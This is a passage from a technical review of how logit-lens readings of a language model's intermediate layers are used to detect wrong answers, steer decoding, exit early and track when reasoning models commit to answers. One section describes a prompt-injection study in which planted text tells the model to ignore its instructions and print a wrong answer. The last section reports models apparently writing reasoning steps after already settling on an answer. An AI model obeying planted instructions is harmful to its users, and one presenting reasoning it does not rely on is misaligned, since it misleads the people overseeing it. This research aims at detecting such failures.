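Kim and colleagues found that the average probability of the final answer rises at similar layers for right and wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues saw clearer differences, but between differently worded prompts. Similar average timing is compatible with an AUROC of 0.8, because a detector can use more than the timing of the rise.

A classifier can use the height of the curve. Suppose right and wrong answers both rise at layer 20, but right answers level off at 75% on average and wrong ones at 55%, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. If the heights are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.83 even though the timing is identical. Heights can vary widely. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024), nearly every layer's update lowered the average loss of the intermediate prediction on a set of idioms, but the final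 cross-entropy ranged from 0.002, which is near certainty, to 3.9.

A detector can also combine layers. Suppose that the average curves for right and wrong answers coincide at layer 24, and that right answers are 4 points higher at layer 28. If the probability at each layer varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap is nearly invisible on a plot, and layer 28 alone gives an AUROC of 0.56. But a question with a high probability at one layer usually has a high probability at the other. If the correlation between the layers is 0.98, the change from layer 24 to layer 28 has a standard deviation of only 4 points, and the AUROC of that change is 0.76. In general, if $\delta$ is the vector of differences between the two average curves and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features within each group, the best linear detector for normally distributed features achieves

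$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad D^2 = \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

A plot of the averages shows only $\delta$. The detector also benefits from $\Sigma$, which the plot leaves out.

Right and wrong answers can have the same average probability even when the wrong answers fall into two groups, one with higher probabilities than the right answers and one with lower. A linear classifier given only one such probability can't separate right from wrong, but a decision tree can do it with two thresholds, which is one reason to use a random forest.

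Reading the final height takes no lens, so only differences in how the curve gets there would justify reading the earlier layers.

### What do the earlier layers add?

Liu and colleagues trained random forests to tell right answers from wrong ones, some using features from the final layer alone and others using features from all the earlier layers. The forests using the earlier layers had a higher AUROC in all six models. They did about as well as forests using all the layers, including the final one.

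On TriviaQA, however, the forests relied most on the final layer's entropy and cross-entropy for every model. Features from roughly the last five layers also mattered more than the rest.

These results are compatible. The second-to-last layer usually makes nearly the same prediction as the last, so a detector without the final layer can use that one instead. The earlier layers also supply dozens of times as many features as the final layer, and a forest can average out noise across them. So the advantage of the earlier layers doesn't show that the middle of the network holds information about correctness that the output lacks. A better test would start with a detailed description of the final distribution, then add the earlier layers in groups, leaving the last five until the end.

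The researchers also trained a separate detector on each layer, and the detectors for early layers did about as well as those for late ones. They take this as a sign that information about correctness is available early. But three of the four kinds of feature depend on the token the model eventually generated, which isn't known until the model has run to the end. That token's rank in an early layer partly reflects what kind of token it is. If a model tends to be wrong about obscure people, and obscure names start with rare tokens, an early-layer detector can succeed by picking out rare tokens. It would then be measuring how hard the question is, and the early layers need not have computed anything about whether the answer is right.

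Srey and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing 19 kinds of feature on the same answers with the same linear classifier, across seven datasets and five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One feature set was the ten highest probabilities in the final distribution, averaged over the answer's tokens. Another used the same ten numbers from every layer, computed with the logit lens. Adding the layers reliably improved the AUROC. Because the ten numbers describe the output better than entropy alone does, this is better evidence that the earlier layers add something, though it doesn't show which layers are responsible.

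### Is the comparison with hidden states fair?

In the table, lens readings beat raw hidden states in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the two detectors received very different inputs. The lens features covered every layer and position, whereas each hidden-state detector used one layer at the position that produces the first token of the answer, where an error in the second half of a name may leave little trace. The comparisons therefore don't show that a lens makes correctness easier to detect. The logit lens computes its readings from hidden states, so it can't add information that they lack.

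The choice of classifier also favours the lens over the hidden states. Each split in a decision tree uses one coordinate, but information in hidden states usually lies along directions that combine thousands of coordinates. A linear classifier can find such a direction easily, while a forest has to approximate it with many splits. Entropy and rank each already condense the relevant coordinates into one number. However, the researchers report only the best layer for the hidden states, which gives them an advantage.

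The hidden-state results also look odd. Hidden states had the higher share of correct verdicts in six of the 12 comparisons. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, they were right 78.5% of the time with an AUROC of 0.62, while the logit lens was right 77.4% of the time with an AUROC of 0.75. This could happen if the researchers computed the AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts for one method and from graded scores for the other. That is only a guess, but the gap between the two methods deserves less weight than the table suggests.

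The ranking changes when the training and test questions come from the same dataset. In that setting, Srey and colleagues found that hidden states and attention patterns, read by a simple linear classifier, were among the strongest features. More flexible classifiers improved weak features but hardly helped these. So lens readings are a convenient summary of the hidden states for detecting wrong answers, but no better than using the hidden states directly.

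### Length and other giveaways

A detector can score well without measuring uncertainty. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer and vary more in length, and that simple length statistics often matched or beat more complicated detectors.

The features in *LLM Microscope* could reveal an answer's length. They cover every position in the answer, but a random forest needs the same number of inputs each time. Padding short answers with blanks would reveal their length. Averaging over positions would hide length better, but not completely, because later tokens are often easier to predict and long answers have more of them. Liu and colleagues describe no test that controls for length. They asked for a word or phrase, which limits the problem. But they counted unattempted questions as wrong, and "I'm not able to answer that" is easy to tell from "Octopussy" by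 its length or first token. Detecting such replies raises a detector's score, even though any user can see that they don't answer the question.

Length should matter less on MMLU, where the models were told to output only a letter. But a pattern-matching program extracted the letters, so a reply in an unexpected format may have counted as wrong. This might help explain why Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.94, which is 0.10 above the next-best model.

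The features are also ambiguous. The main description uses the rank of the token that the model generated, but an appendix refers to the rank of the "correct" token. Taken literally, this would mean that the detector uses the correct answer. The wording is probably loose, since the researchers state that the detector has no access to that answer.

Length is easy to control for. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted outputs by length into four equal groups and tested a hidden-state detector within each group. The detector's AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980, whereas a detector that relied on length would have lost most of its advantage. Among the longest tenth of outputs, the AUROC was 0.865, but that estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 31 examples.

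The way researchers build benchmarks can also introduce artefacts that give away the right answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that a text-similarity measure that never used the model's internals could get almost perfect scores on widely used hallucination benchmarks. When they compared 22 detectors on 12 open models under conditions that removed such artefacts, most established methods performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were two trained probes on hidden states in the upper layers, one of which was their own. Published AUROCs may therefore be lower once these artefacts are removed.

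### Comparing layers without a vocabulary

Some methods follow the hidden state across layers without decoding it into tokens. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Bu, Zou and colleagues started with logit-lens plots in which familiar names and phrases seemed to stabilise early. They tried measuring each layer's divergence from the final prediction, but the curves for individual tokens were too noisy, so they used the cosine similarity $s_\ell$ between the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and the final hidden state.

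For each token, the method smooths this curve and finds the layer $\tau$ where it bends most sharply. It then computes a stability score, which is high if the similarity varies little before $\tau$, and a convergence score, which is the average slope after $\tau$. The method, which uses no trained classifier, averages the two scores and weights each token by the attention it receives from one head in the last layer.

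This score beat all the baselines on four question-answering datasets and six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.014 to 0.084 higher than that of length-normalised predictive entropy, a baseline that uses only the model's output probabilities, and the average gain was about 0.046. For Llama 8B on Natural Questions, for example, the AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.756 for that baseline.

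But it is hard to see why the method works. The similarity at the last layer is always 1, because it compares the final state with itself, so all the middle terms in the convergence score cancel:

$$\frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{\ell=\tau+1}^{L}\left(s_\ell - s_{\ell-1}\right) = \frac{1-s_\tau}{L-\tau}$$

In a 32-layer model, a token with a similarity of 0.5 at the bend scores 0.042 if the bend is at layer 20 and 0.125 if it is at layer 28. The method treats a high score as confidence, so it rates the token that converged later as more confident, which contradicts the observation that motivated the method.

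The two scores also do badly on their own. For Qwen 7B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the stability score had an AUROC of 0.410 and the convergence score 0.498, yet their equally weighted average reached 0.719. This would be impossible if the scores were normally distributed among the right answers and among the wrong ones, because an AUROC below 0.5 would then mean that wrong answers score higher on average, and averaging two such scores can't reverse that order. Real scores needn't be normally distributed, but Bu and colleagues explain the result only by saying that the two scores complement each other. The result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

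Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, apply softmax to the coordinates of each layer's hidden state, which gives it the form of a probability distribution, and then compute the KL divergence between every pair of layers. For a 32-layer model, this gives a map of 1,024 numbers, and they train a classifier built from decision trees to predict correctness from the map. The "probabilities" belong to coordinates of the hidden state, so they don't show which tokens the model is considering. A few outlier dimensions could also dominate them, because softmax gives most of the weight to the largest entries.

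They tested the maps on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B, and compared them mainly with linear probes on hidden states. They measured performance by AUPRC, which resembles AUROC but depends on how common errors are. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the maps scored 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower than the probes. The researchers left out comparisons with the final layer's entropy or margin because such measures are known to be unreliable on new kinds of data and don't use internal signals. The results therefore don't show whether the maps beat these measures, which take almost no extra computation.

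### Yes-or-no questions about pictures

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, did include such a baseline. They tested three models that take images and text, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions about whether an object appears in a picture. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether the model's answer was right:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 7B | PaliGemma 3B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
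|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Output entropy | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Logit-lens truth margin | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The logit lens's apparent gain of 0.10 to 0.18 over output confidence depends on knowing the correct answers. It comes from the truth margin, which is the logit of the correct token minus the highest logit of any other token. At the last layer, this margin is positive exactly when the model's top answer is right, so it would be a perfect detector there by definition. The 0.72 measures how far an intermediate prediction already agrees with the reference answer, not how well anyone could detect errors on questions with unknown answers. To build a usable detector, a researcher would have to replace the correct token with the model's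 own answer, and the margin might then do no better than output confidence.

Once trained, the hidden-state probe doesn't need the answer key. Its AUROC was higher than that of output confidence by 0.41 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.18 for PaliGemma and 0.44 for Qwen2-VL, by far the largest gains in this group of studies. Part of the gain may come from detecting whether the model is about to answer "yes" or "no". If a model answers "yes" too often, its "no" answers are more reliable, and a confidence score doesn't show which answer it gave. Detecting the answer is unlikely to explain an AUROC above 0.95, but a baseline that used only the model's answer would have been useful.

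The probe's gains were smaller or absent on other benchmarks. Across the three models and four benchmarks, the probe beat output confidence in only seven of 12 cases. Output confidence can be nearly useless on one set of questions and better than a trained probe on another. For PaliGemma, output confidence reached 0.89 on general questions about images, compared with 0.80 for the probe, and 0.86 on questions about text in images, compared with 0.81.

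### New datasets

Liu and colleagues trained and tested each detector on questions from the same dataset, which is the easiest case. A detector may learn that answers about sports are usually right, or that mistakes are more common in a certain format, and these patterns may not hold in other datasets.

Srey and colleagues trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. Performance dropped clearly even when both datasets had the same format, as with TriviaQA and SciQ, which both ask for short factual answers. It dropped further when the format changed, for instance from short answers to multiple choice. Hidden states and attention patterns lost much of the advantage they had on familiar questions. Simpler summaries, such as the final layer's ten highest probabilities, held up better. More flexible classifiers, such as random forests, generally made transfer worse.

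Badash and colleagues' cross-layer maps show the same trade-off. They were slightly worse than probes on familiar datasets but better on new ones, by 2.9 points of AUPRC for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.4 for Mistral-7B and 1.0 for Qwen3-14B. A map has about a thousand numbers, compared with four or five thousand in a hidden state, so the classifier may have less to overfit.

The researchers also report large gains in how accurate the detector's probabilities are, up to 21 points for Llama on new datasets. They measure this as one minus the Brier loss (the average squared error of the probabilities), so higher is better. But some published values are strangely low. In a test on a compressed version of Qwen3-14B, the maps average 0.37 and the probes 0.32, whereas a detector that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.75. If the table instead shows the loss itself, the probes beat the maps. The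 AUPRC results don't have this problem, but they support only a small advantage for the maps.

Srey and colleagues also tested a harder kind of transfer by training linear detectors on all seven datasets together and applying them to individual factual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. One detector used the logit-lens probabilities from every layer. For Qwen-3-8B, the detectors based on compact features were among the best methods on average. For Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, methods that need no training, such as output entropy or agreement between several sampled answers, were often as good or better. Performance was modest overall, and some features performed at about chance level on some subjects. An AUROC of 0.8 on trivia questions is therefore a poor guide to how well the same detector would work on an essay.

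### Spotting planted instructions

A detector can also look for unusual trajectories without examples of right and wrong answers. Belrose and colleagues used this to detect prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in a model's input to change its behaviour. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine tasks. Some prompts also included a message telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

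They used the tuned lens to record the log-probability of every answer option at each layer. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to these layer-by-layer trajectories, using only normal prompts. One detector measures how easily random splits of the data isolate a point, and the other checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. The fitting data contained no planted instructions, so detection couldn't depend on memorised examples of the attack.

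With the tuned lens, both detectors had an AUROC of 0.98 or higher on five of the nine tasks. They mostly did worse with the logit lens. On a film-review task, for example, they reached 0.78 and 0.61, compared with 1.00 for both with the tuned lens. The quality of the lens therefore mattered, unlike in *LLM Microscope*. This may be because outlier detectors have no labels to help them learn which distortions to ignore.

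However, a simpler baseline did just as well on those five tasks. It measures how far the hidden state at the middle layer is from the states that normal prompts produce. The baseline also matched or beat the better of the two tuned-lens detectors on three of the other four tasks. On MC TACO, a set of questions about time, it had an AUROC of 1.00, against 0.74 for the trajectories. The trajectories did better only on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, with 0.81 against 0.57. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the methods, since the baseline uses a detailed description of one layer and the trajectories use a brief description of every layer.

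Detection was often easiest where the attack worked best. On three of the five tasks with near-perfect detection, the planted instruction reduced Pythia's accuracy to zero. The final probabilities may have been unusual enough to reveal the attack without any earlier layers, but the experiment didn't test this. Unlike the normal prompts, the attacked prompts also contained an extra sentence, so the detectors could be detecting any unfamiliar text at that point. Adding harmless sentences of the same length and format to the normal prompts would test this second possibility.

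## Does acting on the readings improve the output?

Researchers have used intermediate predictions to make models more truthful and faster, with limited success on current models. Subtracting an earlier layer's prediction from the final one raised the truthfulness scores of the first LLaMA models but does little for most newer ones. Stopping at an earlier layer can make a model two to three times faster, but mainly if researchers trained the model to give usable predictions there.

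### Subtracting an earlier prediction

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, applied the logit lens to LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model. The prediction stopped changing around the middle layers for words like "the", but was still changing in the last few layers for dates and names such as "Wole Soyinka". They inferred that the higher layers add factual knowledge, so a token whose probability rises a lot in those layers is more likely to be correct. In their example, which asks for the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the higher layers.

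DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) uses this idea each time the model picks a token:

1. Decode a set of candidate earlier layers with the logit lens.
2. Choose the layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from the final one. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint.
3. Discard every token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability.
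4. Score each remaining token by $\log p_L(v) - \log p_M(v)$ and apply softmax.

Suppose a model with three tokens in its vocabulary has to name the capital of Washington State, and the candidates are layers 16 and 24:

| | Seattle | Olympia | Tacoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | .81 | .18 | .01 |
| Layer 24 | .60 | .37 | .03 |
| Final layer | .54 | .42 | .04 |
| Final divided by layer 16 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
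| DoLa's output | 22% | 78% | 0% |

The divergence from the final layer is 0.062 bits for layer 16 and 0.003 bits for layer 24, so DoLa uses layer 16. The cutoff of 0.054 removes "Tacoma". Softmax turns the other two scores back into ratios and divides them by their total, which gives "Olympia" 78%. Without the cutoff, "Tacoma" would win with 57%, because the ratios measure only how much a probability grew, and a tiny probability can quadruple and still be small.

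Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the score for written answers that are both true and informative by 12 to 17 points. It raised accuracy on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, by 1 to 4 points. Generating text with DoLa took at most 8% longer.

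DoLa's results depended heavily on the choice of layer. DoLa used validation data to pick the range of candidate layers, and the best range was in the upper layers for TruthfulQA but in the lower layers for the other tasks. Picking a layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding. DoLa also didn't help a small GPT-2 model.

### Part of the gain came from the scoring

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families and found a problem with the original multiple-choice scores. Researchers normally score an answer option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total. Chuang and colleagues added up DoLa's scores without applying softmax first. These scores were positive, so each extra token raised the total. This favoured long options, and on TruthfulQA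 the longest option is often the right one.

Da Silva and colleagues recomputed the results with softmax. They also tried adding a constant of 20 to the final layer's logits, without softmax and without using any earlier layer. The table shows the share of probability on true answers:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Constant added, no earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
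| LLaMA 7B | 41% | 52% | 62% | 62% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37% | 53% | 60% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 44% | 62% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 49% | 63% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 48% | 63% | 64% |
| OLMo 7B | 40% | 40% | 61% | 52% |

With softmax, DoLa still helps LLaMA 7B and Pythia but does almost nothing for the other four models. Even for LLaMA 7B, at the original cutoff of a tenth, DoLa didn't raise the share of questions on which the true option scored highest (25.5%, against 25.7% for ordinary decoding). The share reached 31.8% only when the researchers removed the cutoff.

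The constant works so well probably because early logit-lens readings are often nearly flat. If layer $M$ gives each of $V$ tokens the same probability, DoLa's score is

$$\log p_L(v) - \log\frac{1}{V} = \log p_L(v) + \log V$$

For LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this adds about 10.4 to the log-probability of every token. An option three tokens longer than another therefore gains about 31 more in total log-probability from its length alone.

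The scoring problem doesn't affect the original results for written answers, but later tests of those are also less favourable.

### Did the earlier layer hold an error?

DoLa changes the answer from "Seattle" to "Olympia" only if the earlier layer favours "Seattle" over "Olympia" more strongly than the final layer does:

$$\frac{p_M(\text{Seattle})}{p_M(\text{Olympia})} > \frac{p_L(\text{Seattle})}{p_L(\text{Olympia})}$$

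In the example, the ratio on the right is 1.29. Layer 16's ratio is well above that, but so is the ratio for a layer that gives "Seattle" 0.02% and "Olympia" 0.01% and ranks thousands of other tokens higher. "Seattle" would not be that layer's guess. The layer might favour it slightly over "Olympia" because the word is more common, or because the lens distorts the reading. So when DoLa fixes an answer, this doesn't show that the earlier layer predicted the wrong one.

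If the earlier layer's prediction is flat, the ratio on the left is 1. DoLa then keeps the final layer's ranking, so it can't fix that layer's errors. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found nearly this situation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 1,000 trivia prompts, the earlier layers that DoLa chose had an average entropy of about 17 bits, which is practically the maximum for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. On average, fewer than one of the chosen layer's top 25 tokens was also in the final layer's top 25.

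DoLa therefore made little difference to this model on most tasks. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 67.3% on TriviaQA and from 77.2% to 78.2% on GSM8K's maths problems, and fell from 75.4% to 73.4% on StrategyQA. On TruthfulQA, the combined score for the truth and informativeness of written answers rose from 37% to 53%, but the share of true answers fell from 89% to 79%. The improvement came entirely from more informative answers. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model can raise its combined score by giving such replies less often.

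Yu and colleagues got better results by contrasting the full model with a copy that skipped a few layers. Because the copy ran all the other layers, it still produced a sharp distribution and shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. The contrast raised accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K but by only half a point on TriviaQA. Contrast can therefore help without any reading from an earlier layer, since the copy's output isn't an intermediate prediction.

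The step that discards implausible tokens can also improve the output by itself if the baseline picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found that, in models that process images as well as text, this step alone matched several contrastive methods because it makes random sampling behave much like always choosing the top token. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a baseline that always chooses the top token.

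### Later variants and confident errors

Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, point out a weakness in DoLa's choice of layer. If the most different layer were the best one to subtract, a wider choice of layers should help, but in Llama 2 7B it made the results worse. SLED therefore uses all the earlier layers. It treats the change in logits from each layer to the last as a step towards the truth, and estimates which token the step points to. With $z$ for the logits and $e_i$ for a vector that has 1 at token $i$ and 0 elsewhere, each layer's support for token $i$ depends on

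$$\cos\big(z_\ell - z_L,\; p_\ell - e_i\big)$$

SLED sets negative values to zero, squares the rest, combines them across layers into a distribution $m$, and moves the final logits a small step towards it:

$$z_L(i) \;\leftarrow\; z_L(i) - \alpha\,\big(p_L(i) - m(i)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the earlier layer is nearly flat, $p_\ell - e_i$ is close to $-e_i$, and the cosine is highest for the token whose logit rose most. Like DoLa, SLED then rewards late gains.

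*Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) describes a word problem about a discount in which the model writes "6 x 10 =" instead of "6 x 10 x 0.9". According to the article, many intermediate layers predict "x" after "6 x 10". But in a similar example in the original paper, the tokens listed for each layer are SLED's estimates, not the layer's own top predictions. The estimate for a layer can be "x" even if the layer ranks "x" far down, as long as the logit for "x" rises in later layers. So the example doesn't show that the intermediate layers predicted the right continuation before the model got it wrong.

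SLED's developers report improvements of up to 20% over existing decoding methods on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models, and of up to 16% in tests that included Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) reproduced the Llama 2 results, but needed the SLED team's help and a new search for settings to make the method work on newer models. That search used GSM8K, so good scores on that benchmark may partly reflect the tuning. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's logits across layers and uses it to adjust the prediction, with reported gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and 7.3% on GSM8K.

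All these methods rely on the later layers being more accurate than the earlier ones. When a model overthinks, as GPT-J does when it copies wrong labels from its prompt, the wrong answer gains probability in the later layers, and rewarding those gains would make the error worse.

Layer contrast also does little against confident mistakes. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers whose tokens the model gave an average probability of at least 95%. These errors were 10 to 35 times as common in instruction-tuned models as in their base versions. The researchers tested DoLa and four other fixes that don't require retraining. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers.

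DoLa's cutoff guarantees much of this failure. In the original setting, DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. If the top token has a probability above 91%, the others share less than 9%, so none of them qualifies and DoLa has to keep the top token, whatever the earlier layers contain. A looser cutoff would allow a change, but the readings may offer little basis for one. Huang and colleagues found that confident right and wrong answers in Mistral-7B both settled in the last 15% of layers. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer.

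### Stopping when the model is confident

Early exit assumes that some earlier layers' predictions are already good enough. This is compatible with DoLa's premise, since a model could settle on "the" halfway through its layers but need all of them for a name. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early-exit method called CALM. After each layer, CALM computes a confidence score, such as the difference between the probabilities of the top two tokens. If the score reaches a threshold, the model outputs the top token and skips the remaining layers.

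When a token skips layers, its hidden states at those layers are never computed, but later tokens need to attend to them. CALM copies the token's last computed state into the skipped layers. This barely affected summary quality in a test with a perfect exit rule, which stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the full model's. The model used 1.5 of its eight layers on average, and its summaries scored 38.24 on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model.

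A real exit rule makes mistakes, so CALM sets the threshold with a statistical test. The user chooses a tolerance $\delta$, for instance an average difference of 0.1 between the early-exit text and the full model's text on a scale from 0 to 1. CALM compares the two on $n$ calibration prompts, starting with the strictest threshold. If the measured average difference is $\hat{E}$, below $\delta$, the chance of getting a result this low when the true average is above $\delta$ is at most

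$$e^{-2n(\delta-\hat{E})^2}$$

If this is 5% or less, CALM accepts the threshold and tries a looser one. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With 600 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, the measured average must be about 0.05 or lower for a threshold to pass. (The published experiments use a tighter bound.) The procedure has at least a 95% chance of choosing a threshold that keeps the true average within the tolerance, if new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. This guarantee does not apply to individual outputs.

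Schuster and colleagues tested CALM on T5, a model from Google. In the version below, the tolerance limits how much worse the output may score against human reference texts, again on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Layers used (of 8), tolerance 0.02 | Speed-up | Layers used (of 8), tolerance 0.05 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 3.75 | 2.0× | 1.73 | 3.5× |
| English to French | 3.19 | 2.1× | 1.96 | 2.7× |
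| Answering questions | 1.65 | 1.6× | 1.65 | 1.6× |

The method saves time but not always computation. Computing the margin means multiplying the hidden state by the whole unembedding after every layer, which roughly doubled the decoder's total arithmetic in the summarising runs. The speed-up depends on running these checks in parallel with the next layer.

### Agreement with the full model

When CALM compares an early exit with the full model's text, a mistake that both make counts as a success. For example, if layer 2 and layer 8 give the same wrong date, stopping at layer 2 counts as safe. The comparison also penalises an early exit that avoids overthinking, because its right answer differs from the full model's wrong one.

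The version with reference texts comes closer to testing quality, but it counts only losses. If stopping early improves an output, CALM records a loss of zero. In one of Schuster and colleagues' examples, a looser threshold produced a summary that was further from the full model's text but scored better against the reference. Successful early exit therefore shows that later layers would have made little difference on the chosen measure, but it doesn't show whether the output is true.

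### Do ordinary models allow early exit?

CALM's results are weak evidence about whether ordinary models finish early, because Schuster and colleagues trained T5 to do so. They trained it on a weighted average of the prediction errors of all eight layers, with more weight on higher ones, so the early layers learned to produce states that the unembedding could convert into predictions. The figure of 1.5 layers per token also excludes T5's encoder, a separate stack of layers that processes the whole input before the model writes anything.

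Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested models without such training. Their exit rule had access to information that no real system would have, namely how similar each layer's logits were to the final ones. For each model, they looked for the threshold that skipped the most layers while costing at most 5 points of accuracy:

| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
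|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.3% | 4.5% |

Wei and colleagues call these results an upper bound, but a better rule could skip more layers. Their rule wouldn't exit at a layer that ranks the right next token first if its other logits still differ from the final ones. The possible savings still look small for factual answers. In the 32-layer models that Huang and colleagues tested, the top token of confident answers settled between layers 27 and 31, which leaves at most five layers to skip.

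*TIDE* (2026) also found late convergence on ordinary text. With a strict threshold, all of the roughly 340,000 tokens from a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model met the convergence criterion only at layer 31 of 32. Qwen3 8B and GPT-2 also met it only at the last checkpoint before the output, though a looser threshold would have allowed earlier exits.

Training seems to reduce the opportunities for early exit. Wei and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia 12B became less similar to the final layer as training progressed. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B was also less suited to early exit than its base version. Larger models within a family usually scored better on the researchers' measure of suitability, so the results for small models may understate what is possible in large ones.

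Trained exits could still make models much faster. *River-LLM* (2026) added trained exit layers to Llama 3.2 1B and calculated a 3.3-fold speed-up on GSM8K, with a 6% drop in accuracy. The calculation assumes that deciding when to exit and filling in the missing states take no time.

Serving many users at once makes the savings harder to achieve, because systems usually process tokens from different users in batches, and the tokens in a batch are rarely ready to exit at the same layer. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) measured this on a version of Llama 2 13B trained for early exit. Letting the whole batch exit when most of its tokens were ready lost most of the model's accuracy. Waiting until every token was ready preserved accuracy, but the batch almost never exited early, so it ran no faster than the full model.

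## Do the readings work when a model writes out its reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have started to use lenses to find the point in the text where a model settles on its answer. The readings give some information about this point, but none of the studies shows that they add anything to measures based on the model's outputs alone.

### Two directions of change

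A prediction trajectory runs through the layers at one text position. Written reasoning adds a second direction, because the answer a model would give can change from one step of the text to the next. Suppose a researcher interrupts a 30-layer model after each of three steps, asks for its answer, and reads the top-ranked option at three layers:

| | Question 1, step 1 | Question 1, step 2 | Question 1, step 3 | Question 2, step 1 | Question 2, step 2 | Question 2, step 3 |
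|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | A | A | A | A | A | C |
| Layer 20 | A | A | A | A | A | C |
| Layer 30 (output) | C | C | C | A | A | C |

On question 1, the top option flips between layers 20 and 30 at every step, but the model's answer stays the same throughout its written reasoning. On question 2, every layer's top option matches the output at each step, and the answer changes at the third step. Prediction depth describes a single column, or one step. Someone who sees only the outputs has just the bottom row, so they can see the change on question 2 but not the flips on question 1.

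The researcher needs to ask for the answer because otherwise the last layer's reading is the probability of the next word of the model's reasoning, which might be "Next". A low reading for "C" would then not mean that the model has no answer yet.

### When does the model commit to an answer?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to find when this commitment happens. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 3 27B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and the same three sizes after training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The models solved problems from seven benchmarks in mathematics, logic, planning and science.

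The researchers split each response into steps and read the probability of the correct answer's token at the end of each one. They counted the model as committed if this probability was above 30%, and the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared. The two labels matched on 61.9% of steps on average. The rate ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning problems, to 91.6% for the 7B DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

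Their main conclusion is that models often settle on an answer and then keep writing as if they were still working it out. Of 168,302 mismatch events, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", their term for steps in which the answer's probability hardly changes. In one example, the 32B DeepSeek model assigned the right answer a probability above 80% after the first step of a ProsQA problem and then wrote over 30 more steps.

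However, the definition of a confabulated step doesn't require commitment. A step qualifies if the two labels disagree and the probability changes by less than 2 percentage points, even if the text has already mentioned the right answer while the lens gives it a steady 1%. Gemma 3 27B's design compresses output probabilities, and the researchers found no response in which the lens showed commitment two or more steps ahead of the text. All 5,880 of the model's mismatches still count as confabulated.

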